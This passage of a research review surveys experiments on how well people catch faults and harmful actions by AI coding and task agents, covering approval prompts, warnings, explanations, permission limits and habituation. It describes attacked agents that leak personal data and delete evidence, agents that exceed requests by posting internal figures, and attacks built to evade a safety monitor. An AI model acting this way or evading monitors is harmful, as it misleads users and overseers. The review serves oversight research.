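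The overall 39% therefore depends on which six faults the researchers chose, and it does not measure how often participants would have objected to correct code. Participants had time, could run their own tests and knew that passing the checks was not enough, which made detection easier than it would be in ordinary use. But nothing real depended on the code, and one participant said he would have checked more in a high-stakes task.

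Participants succeeded on 10 of 36 hidden faults (27.8%) in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers told them how their first three solutions had done. Participants did extra checking in about 91% of tasks in both rounds, but in the second they more often aimed their checks at a particular requirement and understood the results.

Feedback probably contributed, but every participant received it, so there was no comparison group. Participants had also had more practice, and one said that failing a task he thought he had done well made him suspect "a trap in the questions". People who learn that a study contains hidden faults have good reason to look for them, whereas users at home seldom find out which faults they missed.

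### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got, using people's messages to the agent, the tests they ran and their edits.

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault and misread it | 5 |
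| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

In the billing task, a participant making a general check might rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to "check" its code, but neither would necessarily test a refund. A more careful participant might test the requirement for cancelled charges, but the code met it. To expose the fault, the participant had to enter an approved charge and an equal refund for the same member. The total should be zero, but the faulty code would give the full charge. A participant who saw that number without working out the correct total could still accept the code.

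Two thirds of the misses (29 of 43) came from people who did no more than the required checks or a general one. Of the 35 attempts that produced evidence of the fault, 26 ended with a fix. So people mostly failed to think of the right test, and only occasionally failed to understand its result. Asking the same agent to look again doesn't solve this, because the user still hasn't decided what could be wrong.

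A larger experiment suggests a similar explanation. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model, half of which were wrong. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. The programmers recognised 49% of the wrong assertions, about as many as they would have by guessing at random, but they rejected only 26% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

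One program in that study returned the items that two lists have in common. Only 10% of participants caught its wrong assertion, because it looked sensible and failed only if an item appeared twice in the first list. For another program, 75% caught the wrong assertion. Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging some of the same assertions, and several saw at once that this second assertion left out a requirement in the description, that all the numbers be whole. As in the billing task, people did well when they could compare the code with a written list and badly when they had to think of a case that would expose the fault.

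### Does skill help?

In the coding-agent experiment, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden faults they met, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, so even the advanced group left about four in ten unfixed. Skill plausibly helps, but how much is very uncertain. There were only six beginners, who fixed about two faults out of 12, and seven advanced programmers, who fixed about eight out of 14. Participants also rated their own skill. If skill made no difference, a pattern at least this strong would still appear about 4% of the time.

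Kaufman and Murali, by contrast, found that none of programming experience, Python skill, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted who judged correctly. Their sample was more than twice as large, which counts against a strong effect of skill. However, most participants had at least moderate skill, so there were few beginners to compare with the rest. The tasks also differed. Judging an assertion mostly means reading one line closely, while the participants with a coding agent could write and run tests, which experienced programmers probably do better.

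Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between how much people used agents and how many hidden faults they fixed, and frequent users were no more thorough. People who delegate a lot may get practice in giving instructions but little in finding faults, particularly if nobody tells them what they missed.

Despite the skill gradient among programmers, someone who cannot program could still find the billing fault, because the test that exposes it takes knowledge of refunds, not Python. A bakery owner knows that a returned cake should reduce the day's takings, so if her software let her try one sale and one refund, she could see that the total was wrong. She would have little chance of finding the fault by reading the code. The experiments with programmers cannot show how often lay people would think of such a test.

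### Confidence and time as signs of success

Participants who missed a hidden fault were usually sure of their work. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. When they had fixed the fault, their average confidence was only 0.18 points higher in the first round and 0.28 points higher in the second. Confidence hardly fell after participants had seen their first results. The programmers judging assertions also had an average confidence close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so asking reviewers if they are sure would reveal very little about whether they are right.

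People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.14 for faults they fixed and 3.49 for faults they missed. Of the sixteen people who fixed one hidden fault and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed, and only one rated themselves more thorough on the one they missed. But people gave these ratings after the task, when having found a fault would probably make them feel they had been thorough.

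Time spent on a task was a better indicator of whether participants recognised the hidden fault. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they recognised it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which could mean that they were reading or thinking. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the two outcomes, and eye movements did not reliably distinguish them.

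Some of the extra minutes must have gone into fixing the fault after finding it. The gap was smaller in the assertion experiment, where nobody had to fix anything. Catching a wrong assertion took 123 seconds, and accepting one took 97 seconds. Even there, people may have spent the extra time after noticing the fault. When the programmers who thought aloud used an example that would break an assertion, they mostly did so to confirm a suspicion they already had. Making people wait before they approve might therefore do little to help those who have not noticed a fault.

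Participants spent more time on the overlapping classes task, where one of the 12 found the fault, than on the members' charges task, where nine did. Although a very quick approval is a reason to doubt that anyone checked, a slow one doesn't show that the person checked the right thing.

### After a failure that everyone could see

In the tasks with failed checks, the agent's code failed in obvious ways, for example by returning an empty result, and a comment beside the checks pointed to the problem. Participants readily recognised these faults, but the condition is a weak test of detection because they could not hand in the work until the checks passed.

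The failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for task difficulty.

But the second group had only six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive. Over the whole experiment, people fixed about the same share of hidden faults whether the visible failure came before them (40%) or after them (39%). That comparison is also unclear, because everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first round before starting the second. If the short-lived effect is real, one good result ends it, so people using an agent that usually works well would be careful only briefly after each obvious mistake.

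### Grouped and annotated diffs

Separating unrelated changes might help reviewers find faults. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 changed lines in a small arcade game. Half of the reviewers received a new feature and a reorganisation of old code mixed together, and the other half received them as two separate sets of changes. Both versions contained the same three planted faults, and no AI was involved.

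Reviewers of the mixed version found 20 of a possible 42 faults, and reviewers of the separated version found 17, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups took about the same time, but reviewers of the mixed version reported six faults that did not exist, compared with one for the separated version. Separating the changes seems to have reduced mistaken objections without helping people find more real faults. However, with 14 reviewers in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on detection.

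In the assertion experiment, some assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain language. Even comments that described the assertion exactly did not make programmers more accurate than having no comment, and people took about 20 seconds longer when they had a comment to read.

When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers judged 54.3% of assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment. That difference was not clearly more than chance, though the difference between incomplete and exact comments was. Yet confidence rose from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25 with an incomplete one. These programmers could check the comment against the code, but someone who cannot read code has no way to learn about a change the comment leaves out.

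### Showing what a change would do

A text diff can be hard to use even when every word is plain English. In *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied smart-home rules such as "if Alice falls asleep, lock the front door". In one example, the original rules relock the door if someone unlocks it while Alice is asleep and it is night. The revised rules relock it if she is asleep or it is night. The text diff shows a few deleted words and one new rule, and the reader has to work out that the old rules let the door stay unlocked during Alice's afternoon nap and the new ones do not.

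The researchers built displays that work this out for the user. One shows each situation where the two versions behave differently, and the outcome under each version. Another lets the user choose the outcome she wants in each situation, then finds the version that matches. A third lists general guarantees, such as "the front door will always be locked".

The study recruited 107 people online, 44% of whom had no technical background. Each person used one display to decide which sets of rules met a stated goal in six tasks. Three of the tasks had long rules that interacted with each other. Each of the two outcome displays led to more correct answers than the text diff on two of those three. The outcome displays brought no clear gain on the simple tasks. People took about as long and felt about as confident with every display, even when the outcome displays helped them get more right.

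This is the best evidence that lay people can review a change more accurately when they see its effects. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people also approved fewer harmful requests when the prompt gave them the facts behind the action. But the smart-home software could calculate every situation in which two sets of rules would differ, because a home with a few devices has a limited number of states, while no program can list everything that might follow from an agent's edit to a year of accounts. The participants also knew exactly what goal the rules had to meet, and they still averaged only 2.9 correct answers on the six tasks.

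When neither version guaranteed anything, the display of general guarantees showed only a message that there were no patterns. Some participants thought the display was broken, and a few concluded that the two versions were the same. An agent's approval screen could mislead people in the same way if it listed only certain kinds of effects and a change had none of them.

### Emails, spreadsheets and reports

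Reviewing edits to a document takes no programming skill, and the diffs are easy to read. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes an editor that shows an AI system's suggestions inside the text, with deleted words struck out in red and new words in green. The user accepts or dismisses each suggestion. Thirty-five people, mainly US office and other knowledge workers, used it to tailor emails from a fictional travel agency. The researchers had instructed the model to include subtle factual errors in about half of its replies, and they chose destinations that participants were unlikely to know well, such as Madagascar.

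With the diff alone, participants kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate suggestions. They could see every word that would change, but they couldn't tell from an added sentence about a zoo whether the zoo still existed. Marking new information as unverified and offering web searches raised the rate to 43.5%. When participants also reviewed the finished email separately, they stopped or spotted 73% of the errors. They had only about five minutes per email. The model was GPT-4, and a current assistant would make fewer such errors by accident, but a diff would still not show whether a change is true.

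*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of an agent that edits people's files. In it, 16 Excel users, mostly graduate students, did one task with an ordinary agent that made its changes and summarised them. In another task, the agent paused at each step, highlighted the affected cells and showed the formula with an explanation.

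People preferred the step-by-step version and could describe what the agent had done in more detail. Sessions with it revealed an average of 2.12 problems, compared with 1.75 without it, including those the tool flagged. People met 53% of the tasks' requirements with it and 50% without it. The researchers conclude that taking part in each step exposed errors that a later review would have missed. Some participants said the same, but such small differences among 16 people are weak evidence. One participant said he trusted the step-by-step version more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough", which could cancel some of the benefit.

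In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had never programmed professionally. Instead of code, participants read plain-language accounts of how an AI system had analysed a television maker's sales, and listed any errors they found. A highlighted note warned them that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a bonus.

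Together, the first ten participants found a wide range of real flaws, many of them technical, but they did not detect any one flaw consistently. Most missed that the AI had ignored holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales, although marketers know about holidays. They were better at noticing faulty reasoning in the analysis than things it had left out. Some also objected to sound methods they had misunderstood.

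Virk and Liu then gave 18 new participants accounts divided into clear steps. Detection rose markedly for one flaw, in which the AI was asked to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed it with the steps, compared with five of ten who had read ordinary paragraphs, though groups this small could differ by that much by chance. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. On several other tasks, people found more flaws when the alternatives were listed, even though the flaws had little to do with them. Two participants said the alternatives were too technical or focused too much on method, and some people asked for charts and concrete results they could compare with what they knew of the business.

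## Do warnings and explanations raise detection?

Even with a clearer display, people must find the fault themselves. A product can also flag an action as risky, explain why the agent proposed it, or let the user permit less than the agent requested. Researchers have tested flags and narrower permissions with agents that misbehave, but the main experiments on explanations concern other decisions, such as answering factual questions and solving mazes.

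### Would people notice an agent misleading them?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people from the online panel Prolific everyday and professional tasks to do with AI agents. Nearly nine in ten participants had a degree, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person did three of nine tasks, without knowing that the study was about security. The researchers had arranged for an attack to mislead the agent in every task, so its work contained something wrong or harmful:

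- An agent writing cover letters spelled "University" in German.
- A medical agent reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed.
- An assistant that had just booked a health appointment put "recent heart surgery" in the special requests for a flight.
- A travel agent quoted one company's fare $10 too high, which made its competitor look better.
- An email agent sent personal details to a stranger and deleted the evidence.

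A survey then asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. In the group with the weakest warning, the rate of noticing was 8.6%, counting "unsure" answers as noticing. It was 2.7% when counting only cases where the participant could also describe what had gone wrong. Li and colleagues call these percentages shares of participants, but they are probably shares of tasks, because Li and colleagues also count 85 of the 303 people (28%) as having noticed an attack.

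The study measured whether participants noticed harm, not whether they would have refused to approve it. Nobody had to approve the flight booking, and someone who noticed the heart surgery might still have approved it. Some of the harm was also hard to see. Participants could read the special requests, but they would have had to look up the fare elsewhere, and the email agent had removed the messages that would have revealed the harm. Because every task contained an attack, we can't tell how often the same people would have been suspicious of a task without one.

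Li and colleagues also report that people recognise risky tasks without acting more safely. Participants rated the manipulated depression score 4.33 out of 5 for severity, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. This is weak evidence that people knew about the danger and failed to act on it, because the survey appears to have told them about each manipulation before asking how severe it was, so they may not have known the danger while they were working.

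### From a disclaimer to an alert

Each participant saw one of three warnings.

| Warning | Noticed something wrong | Technical experts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| An icon and reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| An alert that interrupted when the output looked suspicious | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Every group received a warning, but only 24% of people given the disclaimer confirmed having seen it, so that group is close to one without a warning. Rates of noticing were much higher in the reminder and alert groups, and the difference between those two is small enough to be due to chance.

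An alert is itself unusual, so some people may have answered "yes" because of the alert rather than anything they found in the agent's work. The share who could describe the problem is therefore a better measure of detection. It apparently rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert, though the paper labels these figures inconsistently. If that reading is right, alerts helped, but most people who clicked through one still could not describe the problem.

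The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the reported group sizes conflict. The description of the method gives three randomly assigned groups of about 100, while the results give groups of 183, 60 and 60. The difference between the disclaimer and the alert would be too large to be due to chance with either set of numbers, but if the assignment was not random, the groups may have differed in other ways.

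Alerts seem to have worked best where checking was easy. The share of people who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the travel prices and from 9.3% to 15% for the emails. The 60 people who saw alerts were spread over nine tasks, so each figure with alerts comes from about 20 people. The pattern is still plausible, because people can check a letter by reading a page of text but have to visit another company's website to check a fare.

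Alerts could also reassure people. Participants who missed the attack despite reminders or alerts often said they trusted AI systems more afterwards. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Among people who saw alerts, those who missed the attack found the experience more pleasant than those who noticed it. People who see a safety feature may assume that someone else is doing the checking.

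Technical experts noticed slightly less than other participants with all three warnings. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's work while taking its process for granted. They do not test the overall difference, and a rough calculation for the largest group shows it could easily be chance. They also reserved the coding and medical tasks for people with relevant backgrounds, so experts may have had harder tasks. Still, the results suggest that technical knowledge gives little protection here.

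Participants' confidence in their ability to spot problems did not predict whether they noticed them either. Those with high confidence noticed problems 8.0% of the time, and those with low confidence 8.9%. People who trusted the agent less during a task noticed problems more often (23% against 7%), but they reported their trust after the task, when noticing a problem would naturally have lowered it.

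### When an explanation helps

Suppose the bakery owner's agent asks to send a spreadsheet "because the accountant requested last year's figures". The reason may be true even if the spreadsheet also contains staff salaries. She can agree with this kind of explanation, but it may not give her anything to check.

Earlier experiments found that explanations can make people accept advice whether or not it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI system gave its answer and confidence, and some participants also saw its reasons. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, the reasons made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out. On the beer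 reviews, for example, accuracy was 88% with reasons and 89% with only the system's answer and confidence.

For the book reviews, however, the reasons improved accuracy by about five points when the system was wrong. Showing people the case for a second answer also made them less ready to follow the system when it was unsure, but they still had to work out which answer was right, and their final decisions did not clearly improve.

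Explanations from language models have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
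|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so without explanations, wrong answers were more convincing than right ones. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about five. That trade-off is reasonable in a quiz but would be bad for approval prompts, where people already approve almost all harmless requests and can improve substantially only by refusing more harmful ones.

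Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole gap. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly relevant, but an agent's sources may not be.

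Explanations that contradicted themselves did help people catch wrong answers. One answer said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share closer to half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, so the gap may reflect other differences between the questions.

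*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of an AI system's evidence separately from that of its conclusion. Paid raters judged whether sentences written by one AI system were accurate, with help from a second system that searched the web. The study focused on 280 sentences for which the second system had low confidence and its verdicts were right only about 60% of the time. Raters judged 69.3% correctly without help and 73.3% correctly with only the search results and quotations from web pages.

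When the system's hidden verdict was right, raters using that version were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than raters without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Raters who also saw the system's reasoning and verdict were correct around 85% of the time when the verdict was right, but did clearly worse than raters without help when it was wrong. The display carried general warnings in several places that the information could be misleading, but these did not prevent the problem.

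The quoted evidence also stopped making a measurable difference in a later round, when the raters had become better at the task. In that round, the fullest display, which included the system's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. An aid that helps new users in testing could therefore stop helping them, or make them less accurate, once they are experienced.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer the best account of why results differ. They argue that people compare the effort of checking with the effort of accepting, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. In their experiments, people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI suggested the wrong one a fifth of the time.

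In small mazes, drawing the system's route made no difference, because people could solve the maze themselves. In the largest mazes, the drawn route made people less likely to accept wrong exits, since they could see the line pass through a wall. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

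The drawn route worked because it accurately showed the system's mistake. An agent's reason for sending an email seldom does that. The closest equivalent in an approval prompt would show the proposed recipient beside the address the user has on file, so that a mismatch is as visible as a route drawn through a wall. The consequence statements in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* have a similar purpose, and Hossain and colleagues did test them on harmful requests.

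### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people form their own view. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system recommended a replacement, but in a quarter of the pictures it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some people saw the recommendation and its explanation at once. Others had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds before seeing the recommendation.

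When the system was wrong, people who saw its advice at once chose its suggested ingredient 64% of the time. The three obstacles reduced this to 48%. They also raised the rate at which people chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI help chose it 49% of the time, so the obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The obstacles didn't lower overall accuracy, though people found the versions that included them more complex.

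An approval prompt could use the same approach by having the reviewer answer "Who should receive this?" before seeing the agent's choice. This is practical for a large payment, but not for someone approving dozens of files a day. An important difference from the meals is that everyone could see the whole plate, whereas a reviewer often lacks the facts needed to judge an agent's action.

### Options that permit less

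A narrower permission can limit the damage even when the reviewer notices nothing wrong. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and the software it uses. When an agent tries to search a folder for prices, an ordinary prompt might offer "Always Allow" for the search tool, which would also cover a later search of the whole computer. ConLeash instead offers to allow searches in one file or in the sales folder, and prompts the reviewer again if the agent tries to search beyond that. For the bakery, the equivalent might be permission to email the accountant files from one folder.

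Sixteen people recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn tried both kinds of prompt. Nine used AI agents at least daily. Before the study, three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. They watched recordings of six tasks. In four, the agent went beyond the request. In one of these, it posted a summary to the right channel, then posted internal figures in a channel shared with a client.

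Participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. Each permanent permission in ConLeash had a limit, whereas each one in the ordinary version covered everything the tool could do, so the higher rate is not the bad sign it would normally be. ConLeash also automatically answered 41.9% of the agent's requests because they fell within limits the participant had already set.

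These figures measure the kind of permission people gave. They do not show that people detected more harmful requests, because the study does not report, for either prompt, how often participants approved the actions that went beyond the task. A limited permission is safer only if the limit is narrow enough to exclude the harm. For example, someone who lets an agent email the accountant anything from the accounts folder has also let it send the staff salaries.

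In a separate test, the researchers replayed 50 real programming sessions and marked 291 requests that went beyond what the user had already permitted. ConLeash caught 278 of them, while permanently allowing the tool would have caught none. Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, because it checks whether an action is dangerous in itself rather than whether it exceeds an earlier permission. The comparison favours ConLeash, since the researchers marked the requests using ConLeash's definition of a limit.

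A request can also go beyond a limit without causing harm. The 291 requests were a fifth of all requests in those sessions, and many were probably ordinary work in a new folder. ConLeash would have asked about each one it caught, so the result still depends on somebody reading the prompt.

Participants could avoid that dependence by writing firm rules, such as never sending a tax form to anyone else. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of their 48 rules without asking again. The failures came from vague wording, such as "don't touch my photos", which many people would naturally use. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and they felt more confident that later actions would stay within what they intended. That confidence is reasonable if the limits match their intentions, but people in the experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues reported more trust after missing an attack, which is a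 reason not to treat confidence as evidence of safety.

### What an imperfect flag costs

A flag changes how people treat both the requests it marks and the ones it doesn't. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in software, uses two terms from research on people. An error of commission is following an aid's wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem that the aid did not flag. False alarms, by contrast, often lead people to stop using the aid.

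The meal experiment gives some idea of how large the effect of errors of omission could be. Working alone, 49% of people found the right ingredient, but only 8% did when the AI system overlooked it. A missing flag would probably have a smaller effect, since it only leaves out a warning, while the system in the experiment also recommended something else. But the effects could become similar if users come to read the absence of a flag as approval.

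In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers who saw the user's restriction and a full log, but no flags, refused 64% of cumulative violations. The researchers' monitor, tested separately, detected 86% of such violations with complete records and 64% with partial ones. The table gives a worked example, based on these results, of a product that shows the monitor's verdicts as flags. The refusal rates for flagged requests are assumptions, as is the 10% rate for unflagged ones, which is about a sixth of the volunteers' 64%.

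| Violations the monitor flags | Refused when flagged | Refused when not flagged | Refused overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags shown | – | 64% | 64% |
| 86% | 90% | 64% | 86% |
| 86% | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| 64% | 90% | 10% | 61% |
| 86% | 60% | 10% | 53% |

A good flag that people heed is worth having even if they stop checking unflagged actions. With partial records, the same flag leaves them slightly worse off than having no flag, unless they still refuse at least 18% of the violations it misses. The last row shows the result if people also begin to ignore the flags. Assuming that people heed 90% of flags may already be too generous, because three quarters of the interrupting alerts in the misleading-agent study did not lead people to report anything unusual.

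The missed requests are also unlikely to be random, because the monitor, like the volunteers, did worse on cumulative violations than on local ones. Attackers can look for the kinds of violations it misses. When Hossain and colleagues tried attacks designed to evade the monitor, it detected 60 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69.

False flags become a problem when harmful requests are rare. In a test where half the requests were harmful, the monitor raised 107 correct flags and five false ones, so 96% of its flags were right. If only one request in 100 were harmful and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, then in 10,000 requests it would correctly flag about 89 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 410 of the 9,900 harmless ones. More than four in five flags would be false. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 98% of flags would be false, so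 a reviewer would almost always be right to dismiss one.

People could easily learn to ignore warnings that are often false, and attention to any repeated warning fades anyway. Even a justified warning may have only a short effect. Programmers seemed to check more carefully after a failed software test, but only on the next task. It is uncertain how quickly false warnings would undermine approval prompts. Hossain and colleagues showed their volunteers no verdicts, and the misleading-agent study had no honest tasks on which a warning could have been false. The wrong verdicts in the fact-checking experiment included both false alarms and missed errors, but Jain and colleagues combine them, so the experiment cannot show which does more damage.

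The effect may also depend heavily on the setting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people's overreliance on automated systems varies with the task, the interface and whether they are accountable for the result. A bakery owner who would have to apologise to her staff for leaked salaries might keep reading unflagged emails longer than a paid participant would. She would also see far more false flags than any participant in these experiments did.

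## What happens when prompts are many and harmful requests are rare?

In the experiments with prompts and warnings, most participants encountered something harmful every few minutes. Someone using a well-behaved agent may answer hundreds of prompts before seeing one harmful request, and this rarity makes detection harder in two ways.

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it repeatedly. The low-prevalence effect means that people miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. A habituated reviewer stops reading, so her sensitivity falls and she can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A reviewer affected by rarity may still read every prompt, but she needs stronger evidence before she refuses. This shift in response bias lowers both her detection rate and her false denial rate. The two effects are hard to separate in ordinary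 use, because every harmless prompt is both another repetition and another sign that harm is rare.

Most of the evidence is older than AI agents and comes from studies of pop-up dialogs, browser warnings and searches for objects in pictures. Many participants were ordinary computer users, who are more like lay reviewers than the programmers in other tests are.

### Dialogs that people have seen many times

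Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted more often when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement. They accepted less often when the wording was polite and when the buttons presented the choice as voluntary. The researchers' explanation is that licence agreements, which people have to accept to use the software, had trained them to click through anything similar. This is an inference, because the experiment did not vary how many licence agreements anyone had seen. If it is right, people may bring the habit even to an agent's first approval prompt.

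In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) did vary the amount of repetition. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to click "Yes" on as many pop-up dialogs as they could. After one, three or 20 dialogs, the text changed to an instruction to click "No", which would end the task early. Some participants had to swipe the cursor across the text before the "Yes" button would work. In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with the same software. The table shows how many people followed the new instruction the first time it appeared.

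| Dialogs before the change | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

In both experiments, repetition roughly halved the share of people who noticed the change in a plain dialog. The swipe seemed to prevent habituation altogether in 2014, but that result did not fully replicate in 2019, when the share fell from 55% to 37%, a drop unlikely to be chance. At every stage, people still noticed the change more often with the swipe than with the plain dialog. After 20 dialogs, they took about 4.7 seconds to answer with the swipe and 2.0 seconds with the plain dialog.

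More than half of the people shown a plain dialog missed the change after seeing only one earlier dialog, so repetition within the experiment can't explain most of the misses. The task also encouraged fast clicking, and participants lost nothing by missing the change.

Busse and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 1,236 people, in which mistakes seemed to cost money. Participants were told to accept only messages signed by the University of Bonn. Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted a message signed "Unknown". The researchers offered everyone the full bonus afterwards. The threat of losing the bonus lowered the rate of wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points.

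Starting with 20 good messages instead of one raised that rate by 16 points when there was no swipe. This comparison does not separate the effect of habituation from the effect of bad messages being rare, because the group that started with 20 also saw far fewer bad messages later, about three in 41 compared with about half.

A field experiment by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, separates them better. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked phone apps from what they believed was an independent app store. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on this list. They saw about five screens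 each weekday, roughly a third of which included one of the four forbidden permissions.

At the start, students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, those who always saw the same design refused 55%. Forbidden apps were as common in the third week as in the first, so rarity can't explain the fall. Lost attention may not explain all of it either, because students who had installed a forbidden app and seen nothing bad happen could have decided that the rule didn't matter.

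Another group saw screens whose colours, symbols and animations kept changing. Their refusal rate fell too, but only from 87% to 76%. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues had found in a brain-imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and that the drop was smaller when the design kept changing. A new look can get someone to read a prompt without helping her judge whether the attachment is the right one. The students also saw only about 70 screens in three weeks, while a programmer approving actions by hand could see that many in a day.

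Breaks help somewhat. In a separate five-day experiment, Vance and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and brain activity and found that attention to warnings partly recovered overnight. The students also seemed more likely to refuse a forbidden app after at least a day without warnings, although that result was borderline. These findings give some support to Mitchell and colleagues' recommendation that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents, but the bakery owner has nobody to rotate with.

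### Browser warnings that most people heeded

Some warnings remain useful despite habituation. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to 25.4 million full-page security warnings in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary browsing in the spring and early summer of 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the page.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
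|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake built to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all warnings of the first two kinds were correct, and people heeded at least three quarters of them. Identity warnings were often false alarms, usually because someone had set up a legitimate site badly. Chrome users who saw any identity warnings saw an average of 3.7 in about a month, compared with 2.8 for malicious software. These numbers are low and similar, so repetition probably doesn't explain the gap between 70% and 23%, but people did have more reason to disbelieve the identity warnings.

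However, responses to the identity warnings do show signs of fatigue. In Chrome, the most common type made up 56% of these warnings, and people clicked through it 82% of the time. They clicked through the rarest of the three main types 57% of the time, and took longer to do so. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue, but the types also give users different information.

Much of the difference between the two browsers has other causes. Firefox remembered a site the user had accepted and didn't ask again, while Chrome asked every time. Chrome also refused outright to open some important sites when their identity was in doubt, so people never saw warnings they would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

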